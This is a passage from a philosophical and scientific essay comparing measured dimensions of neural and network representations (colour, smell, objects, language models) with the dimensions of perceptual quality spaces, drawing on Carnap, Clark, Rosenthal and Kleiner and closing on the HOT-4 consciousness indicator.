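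The rise in the human estimates also conflicts with the expectation of Lehky and colleagues that dimension falls, or at least never rises, from the retina to the temporal cortex. The linear dimension can rise whenever an area bends or spreads out its input. The Lipschitz theorem makes a rise in the nonlinear estimate hard to explain in image classifiers, but it does not carry over directly to the brain, because brain areas also receive signals from later areas and from memory, so their activity does not depend on the picture alone. Differences in fMRI noise between areas, or a change in how evenly the variance is spread, could also raise the estimates.

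Recordings from single neurons avoid some of the problems of fMRI, but they usually cover fewer images. *Prune and distill* (2022) applied the nonlinear estimator from the work on image classifiers to four successive visual areas in anaesthetised rats, with 131 to 260 units recorded in each area. The rats were shown 38 views of each of ten objects. The study reports that rat visual cortex and deep networks reformat image information in similar ways. But with so few views of each object, the estimates may be as misleading as those for the 40 computer-generated objects in VGG-16.

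## What a measured dimension says about the number of quality dimensions

The dimensions in the eight cases range from 1 to about 150. The table gives one result from each case, with the stimuli and the kind of dimension.

| System | Stimulus set | Kind of dimension | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, colour | Isolated patches on a fixed background | Intrinsic, from matching | 3 |
| People, smell | 144 odorants judged against 146 descriptors | Linear, non-negative axes | 10 |
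| People and VGG-16, everyday objects | Photographs of objects | Linear, non-negative axes | 68 for people, 70 for VGG-16 |
| VGG and ResNet classifiers | Photographs from one category at a time | Intrinsic, TwoNN estimate | About 100 to 120 at the peak |
| Five language models | Sequences of 20 tokens | Intrinsic, Gride estimate for the last token | On the order of ten |
| Three vision-language models | Shapes in 100 hues | Intrinsic, from the closed loop | 1 |
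| Macaque inferotemporal cortex | 806 photographs | Linear, extrapolated to unlimited data | 93 |
| Mouse primary visual cortex | 2,800 natural images | Intrinsic, nonlinear estimate | About 150 |

Everyday objects are the only case in which researchers gave people and a network the same task and counted the dimensions in the same way. The 93 axes in macaque cortex are hard to compare with the peak of 100 to 120 in image classifiers, because the 93 are straight axes for faces, fruit and trees together, while the classifier figure describes how photographs of one category, such as koalas, differ from their nearest neighbours. The macaque figure most like the classifier figure is 40, which Lehky and colleagues obtained by counting neighbours. The ten axes for smell and the estimates of around ten for language models are even harder to compare.

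A network's representation of hue has an intrinsic dimension of 1, as hue does in people, but this is weak evidence of similarity because every closed loop has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The three dimensions for human colour and the hundred for a classifier come from different stimuli as well as different systems, so the larger number is no reason to think that the classifier has more qualities than a person.

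### Single qualities and whole scenes

In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used a dimension number to define the sense of sight. His book *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (The Logical Structure of the World) tries to define all the concepts of science from a small basis. In the system he works out in most detail, the basic elements are a person's whole momentary experiences, and the only basic relation holds when the person remembers one experience as partly similar to another. Friedman (1987) explains in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered* that Carnap thought people can communicate only structure objectively, so he could not define sight by pointing to examples of colours.

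Carnap first grouped the experiences that share a quality, such as a blue spot in a certain part of the visual field. He then sorted the qualities into senses, putting two qualities in the same sense if a chain of similar qualities connects them. Such a chain connects any two tones, but not a tone and a fragrance. In this scheme, sight is the only sense with five dimensions, two for place in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness. Friedman notes that Carnap gave every other sense two, three or four.

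Carnap's five dimensions describe one colour at one place. A scene has a colour at every place, so scenes can vary in many more ways. If the visual field had only 100 places, and the colour at each could vary independently in three dimensions, scenes would have 300 dimensions, though every quality in them would still come from the same five-dimensional space.

Most of these experiments represent each photograph as one point in the activity space of a network layer or brain area, so the measured dimension describes how scenes differ. A layer's activity could vary in a hundred independent ways even if the scenes differed only in how they arranged colours from a three-dimensional space.

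Philosophers disagree about whether place is a quality. Clark argues that it isn't, because a sound with the same qualities could come from somewhere else. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that location is separate from pitch, timbre and loudness. People can tell sounds apart by where they come from, so an experimenter can measure JNDs of location and build a quality space from them. Rosenthal proposes separate spaces for location, size and shape in each sense. Carnap counts five dimensions in a single space for colours at places. Rosenthal would count three for colour and, in a separate space, presumably two for location. Clark would count only the three for colour.

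Shape could add many more quality dimensions. Drawing an outline with k corners takes 2k numbers. Four of them fix its position, size and orientation, which leaves 2k − 4 for its shape, or 2 for a triangle and 36 for an outline with 20 corners. On Rosenthal's view, some of the dimensions measured with photographs could therefore be dimensions of qualities other than colour.

Adding up the dimensions of different families would not give the dimension of any one quality space. Two objects can be alike in colour or in size, but Fleming and Shea suggest that people may not experience any similarity between one object's colour and another's size, although they think this needs testing.

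### An upper limit, and why the estimates do not supply it

Clark's argument that discriminations cannot vary in more independent ways than the internal states behind them seems to lead from a network's dimension to a limit on its qualities. Suppose that the quality q a system has in response to a stimulus depends only on the state h of one layer, so that q = g(h). Suppose also that g is a Lipschitz map, so it stretches distances by a factor of at most L. The proof that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next then applies to g as well, and

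dimension of the qualities ≤ dimension of the layer's states.

If a layer's states for colour patches truly varied in only two ways, a system whose colour qualities depended on that layer could not have a three-dimensional colour space.

The limit holds only for the stimuli used to measure it. It applies only to the intrinsic dimension, because a curved space can need more straight axes than its intrinsic dimension. It also requires that the quality depend only on the measured layer. In a language model, later layers also use the states of earlier tokens, so the last token's state alone may not determine the quality.

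Qualities may not depend on physical states in such an orderly way. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) criticises the common assumption that a structure-preserving mapping connects experience with the brain. His example is a computer game, whose code produces detailed scenes without containing anything that resembles their structure.

The limit needs only a weaker assumption, because g may distort the states or merge several into one. If the game's pictures depend only on a virtual camera's position and orientation, which take six numbers to describe, then the pictures vary in at most six independent ways, however detailed each one is. This holds as long as a small camera movement changes the picture by a limited amount. Measuring a layer's dimension does not test even this weaker assumption about how its qualities depend on its states.

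The more practical problem is that the common estimators tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high. Suppose that a layer has a true dimension of 50 and an estimated dimension of 34, and that the system's qualities vary in 40 independent ways. The true limit of 50 allows 40 quality dimensions, but someone who took 34 as the limit would wrongly rule them out. If we know only that the upper limit is at least 34, we cannot exclude any number of quality dimensions.

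Thin directions cause the same problem at low dimension, as they did when Ansuini and colleagues added random brightness to images of digits. An overestimate would still be a valid upper limit, but a looser one. Noise pushes estimates up, but researchers usually cannot tell which error is larger in a given layer.

If one JND is one unit of distance between qualities, a researcher who knew L could ignore any single direction in which the data are thinner than 1/L, because two states closer together than that cannot differ by a JND. In the earlier example of a strip 0.01 units wide, the next layer had an L of 100,000, so 1/L is 0.00001. The strip's width is a thousand times larger and could span a thousand JNDs, although TwoNN missed it with a sample of 1,000 points. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a safe value of L for a stack of layers, but the product may be so large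 that hardly any direction is thin enough to ignore.

Some upper limits do not depend on estimates. The limit of three for colour patches, in people and in networks, follows from how the eye and the images are built. The number of units in a layer is another limit, but at 4,096 it is too high to be informative.

### Differences the system does not use

Rosenthal holds that a mental quality is what enables a perceiver to tell a stimulus from its barely distinguishable neighbours. On this view, two states do not differ in quality if the system can never respond to them differently, however far apart they are in activation space. Suppose a layer varies in 50 independent ways, but the rest of the network uses only three weighted sums of its activations. An estimator could give the layer a dimension of 50, but the quality space would have at most three dimensions.

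What counts as telling two stimuli apart is harder to decide for an image classifier. If only the chosen label matters, a network with 1,000 labels has 1,000 possible responses and cannot distinguish two photographs it labels "koala". If the probabilities of the labels also matter, the output is 1,000 numbers that add up to 1, so it can vary along up to 999 dimensions. Tiny differences in probability would then separate almost any two photographs.

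Rosenthal's treatment of people supports counting more than changes in a network's label. He accepts any sign that a participant has registered a difference, including forced choices and priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to a later one. He cites experiments by Arnaud Beauny and colleagues (2020) with stimuli so brief that participants could consciously detect them but not consciously identify them. When forced to choose, the participants still identified them well above chance. A JND nonetheless requires a detectable difference in behaviour on a certain share of trials. If a network samples its answers according to their probabilities, a researcher could likewise require a certain change in how often it gives each answer.

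A classifier trained on a layer's activations does not meet this standard, because it can detect a difference that the network never uses. Interventions such as the colour substitutions by Savietto and colleagues give better evidence, because they change the model's output.

Meister's proposal for smell suggests a way to count such differences. A researcher would make small changes to a layer's state instead of to an odour, and build the same kind of sensitivity table, S, from the resulting changes in the output. If the output depends on only three weighted sums, S has at most three non-zero eigenvalues, even if the layer's states vary in 50 ways. Researchers can calculate S for a network from its weights, whereas Meister's experiment on smell would need hundreds of measurements.

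The result would still depend on the task, since a network needs overall brightness to compare light levels but not to recognise digits. The result would also cover only small changes around one state, so researchers would have to repeat the calculation around other states. That fits Rosenthal's approach, which builds the whole space from small steps.

### One dimension of hue, or two, or none

Clark's and Rosenthal's methods can give different counts of quality dimensions even when the people, stimuli and conditions are the same. Hues have one dimension when measured by small steps and two when measured by similarity judgements. Kleiner's analysis of the two methods shows where each number comes from.

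In Clark's method, two stimuli present the same quality if an observer cannot tell them apart and if they match exactly the same other stimuli. The observer then judges which pairs of qualities are more alike. Kleiner describes the result as a network of points whose links are ordered by the similarity of the points they join. This network has no straight axes to count. Axes appear when MDS places the points in an ordinary flat space, which also adds infinitely many positions that correspond to no tested quality. Kleiner thinks mathematical convenience is the only justification for this last step.

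His criticism does not make the two dimensions of hue arbitrary. Take red, yellow, green and blue, and suppose that neighbours on the hue circle always look more alike than opposites. These colours cannot be placed on a straight line so that more similar colours are always closer together. In the order red, yellow, blue, green, for example, yellow is farther from green than from blue, although it should be closer to green. The other possible orders fail in the same way. With straight axes, the order of similarity alone therefore requires at least two dimensions. But a ring satisfies it with one dimension if distance is measured along the ring, so we cannot choose between the two kinds of space from the judgements alone.

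Rosenthal measures the distance between two qualities by the fewest JND steps between them. Kleiner objects that this requires deciding which stimuli count as physical neighbours, since an experimenter must be able to change one stimulus gradually into another. For example, if the stimuli are lights of a single wavelength, the steps from red to violet form a line with two ends. Allowing mixtures of red and violet light joins the ends into a loop, which brings the two colours much closer together but leaves the dimension at 1. When Kleiner raised this problem, Rosenthal answered that physical reality has only one arrangement of stimuli and that experimenters should use it. Kleiner accepts this in theory but doubts that anyone could use it in a laboratory.

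There is also an argument that the dimension should be zero. Carnap used the mathematician Karl Menger's topological definition of dimension, which gives the empty set dimension −1. A space has dimension at most n if each of its points has arbitrarily small surroundings whose boundary has dimension at most n − 1. A short piece of a line ends in two points, which have dimension 0, so a line has dimension 1. A small disc has a circle as its boundary, so a flat sheet has dimension 2. An isolated point can have surroundings that contain only itself and have an empty boundary, so a set of isolated points has dimension 0.

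Carnap assumed that a person has finitely many experiences. The philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed that every sense then has dimension zero, so Carnap cannot identify sight as the sense with five dimensions (Leitgeb, 2008, *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*). Leitgeb mentions that Carnap could avoid this by using the possible states of a person or nervous system, since there may be infinitely many. But this would not suit Carnap's system, which starts from experiences that the person can in principle access.

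Goodman's objection also applies to Rosenthal's spaces if a person can distinguish only finitely many colours. It has the same source as the proof that a language model's states have a dimension of zero. In both cases, researchers can still find a useful dimension by choosing a range of scales. If a person can distinguish 150 hues arranged in a ring, 41 of them lie within 20 steps of any given hue, counting the hue itself, and 81 lie within 40 steps. The count nearly doubles when the distance doubles, so the dimension is about 1. Below one step the count stays at 1, and beyond 75 steps it stays at 150, so the dimension at those scales is 0.

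Another answer is Andrew Lee's 2021 proposal that a quality can occupy a region of a quality space instead of a single point, with less precise qualities occupying larger regions. For example, a colour occupies a larger region when seen slightly away from the centre of gaze than when seen directly. Rosenthal adopts the idea because each JND set contains physically different stimuli that the perceiver cannot tell apart, and these sets can overlap.

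We can work out a space's dimension from how the regions covering it overlap, even when there are only finitely many regions. Short arcs can cover a ring so that no point lies in more than two of them. If small patches cover a sheet, some point must lie in at least three of them, and if small blocks fill a solid, some point must lie in at least four. The dimension is one less than the number of regions that must share a point, so a ring of hues has a dimension of 1. The regions must be small compared with the whole space, so we again have to choose a scale.

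The count is also harder if each colour experience occupies a region of the quality space, because regions can vary in precision as well as position. In a three-dimensional colour space, describing a ball takes four numbers, three for its centre and one for its radius. An ellipsoid, which can be more precise in some directions than in others, takes nine. If attention or distance from the centre of gaze changes precision independently of position in the colour space, colour experiences could vary in more than three ways even though the space has three dimensions. A network's activations might also vary with how clearly an image shows a colour, and an estimator would count that variation along with variation in the colour itself.

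### What the rest of the structure adds

The number of dimensions does not identify the qualities. For colours of equal brightness, Clark notes, hue and saturation describe the same plane as a red–green axis and a yellow–blue axis, so we cannot tell which pair the nervous system uses from the fact that there are two dimensions. Two spaces can also have the same number of dimensions but different structures. People and VGG-16 had almost the same number of object dimensions, but their spaces were structured differently.

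Carnap needed more than dimension numbers for the same reason. He illustrated his method with an unlabelled railway map that shows only the connections between stations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* supplement recounts. To name the stations, one first looks for the junctions where the most lines meet. If twenty junctions have eight lines each, one then counts the stations between each junction and the next along every line and, if necessary, compares the neighbouring junctions too. The number of lines narrows the search, but identifying a station requires the wider pattern of connections. Similarly, a dimension number rules out some matches between two quality spaces but does not establish any.

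Kleiner gives an exact version of this point. A structure identifies all its members only if every rearrangement of them, apart from leaving everything in place, changes some relation between them. Ordinary flat spaces of two or three dimensions fail this test because they can be rotated onto themselves. Colour space might pass it because it is irregular. Clark points out, for instance, that the most saturated yellow looks more like white than the most saturated red does. These irregularities distinguish one colour from another, and a dimension count leaves them out.

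The number of dimensions therefore matters most if the entire quality space affects each experience. Fleming and Shea attribute this view to Lau and infer from it that a creature able to experience only a single flash of light would not experience it as having any particular colour. Clark similarly holds that a person unable to see green could not see red, because the visual system registers both on one axis. On this view, losing a dimension would change the qualities that remain, so someone without a red–green axis would see a different yellow from other people. Researchers would then need to measure the dimension over the full range of stimuli, because anything they left out could matter.

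Fleming and Shea's weaker alternative is that people experience relations only between the qualities present at the time. However many dimensions the whole space has, n colours need at most n − 1 straight axes, so three colours always fit in a plane. On this alternative, the dimension of the whole space would make no difference to any single experience.

Fleming and Shea also distinguish structuralism as a claim about what experiences are from structuralism as a research method. A researcher using the method can compare the structure of brain activity with the structure of experience without assuming that structure makes an experience what it is. Counting dimensions could be one way to make this comparison. If the states of a brain area truly varied along only two dimensions across a full range of colour patches, that area alone could not support three-dimensional colour experience.

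Which area to measure depends on the theory of consciousness. On some theories, sensory information becomes conscious only when other brain regions represent it again. If qualities depend on that second representation, its dimension limits the number of quality dimensions. On theories that require only a signal marking the sensory state as reliable, the dimension of the sensory state itself would matter. Fleming and Shea argue that theories requiring a second representation are harder to reconcile with the whole-structure view, because that representation would have to reproduce the entire quality space.

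Rosenthal identifies each quality by its barely distinguishable neighbours rather than by its similarity to every other quality in the space, so the relevant number is the dimension around that quality. This dimension may vary across the space, and adding a dimension to a distant part of the space would not change red. Most estimators report an average over a whole layer, which could hide such differences.

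Kleiner proposes that a mathematical structure belongs to experience if some property of experience stays the same whenever a change from one experience to another preserves the structure, and changes whenever the structure is not preserved. He doubts that the distances in Rosenthal's spaces meet this standard, because people do not experience two colours as a certain number of steps apart.

On Kleiner's view, a statement such as "colour experience has three dimensions" is incomplete without the method that defines the space. The number is still meaningful, because it reflects a fact about what people can see, namely that two primaries cannot match every colour. But a number from one method cannot replace a number from another. A dimension that depends on distances also requires evidence that those distances correspond to something in experience, and nobody knows whether a neural network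 has any experience.

### Whether any count bears on HOT-4

HOT-4 requires sparse and smooth coding but doesn't specify a number of dimensions, so measuring 3 or 100 dimensions can't by itself show whether a network meets it. The number can still be indirect evidence about both sparsity and smoothness.

A code that varies continuously must have an intrinsic dimension above zero. Seven isolated weekday states have dimension zero, so they would not form such a code. But a positive TwoNN estimate does not establish continuity, because closely spaced but separate points also produce a positive estimate. Testing states between the sampled ones, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays, is more informative than a dimension count.

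A low linear dimension can rule out some kinds of sparse code. If hues lie on a flat circle, each unit's activity rises and falls once around it, as a + b cos(θ − φ). If the unit responds to hue, b is not zero and this function takes any value at most twice per turn, so the unit cannot stay silent over a range of hues. For most units to be silent most of the time, the loop of hues must span more than two linear dimensions. However, a high linear dimension does not show that a code is sparse, because a rotation can remove the sparseness without changing the linear dimension.

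Researchers can check sparseness and smoothness directly by recording how many units respond to each stimulus and how their activity changes between similar stimuli. A dimension count would add little to those measurements.
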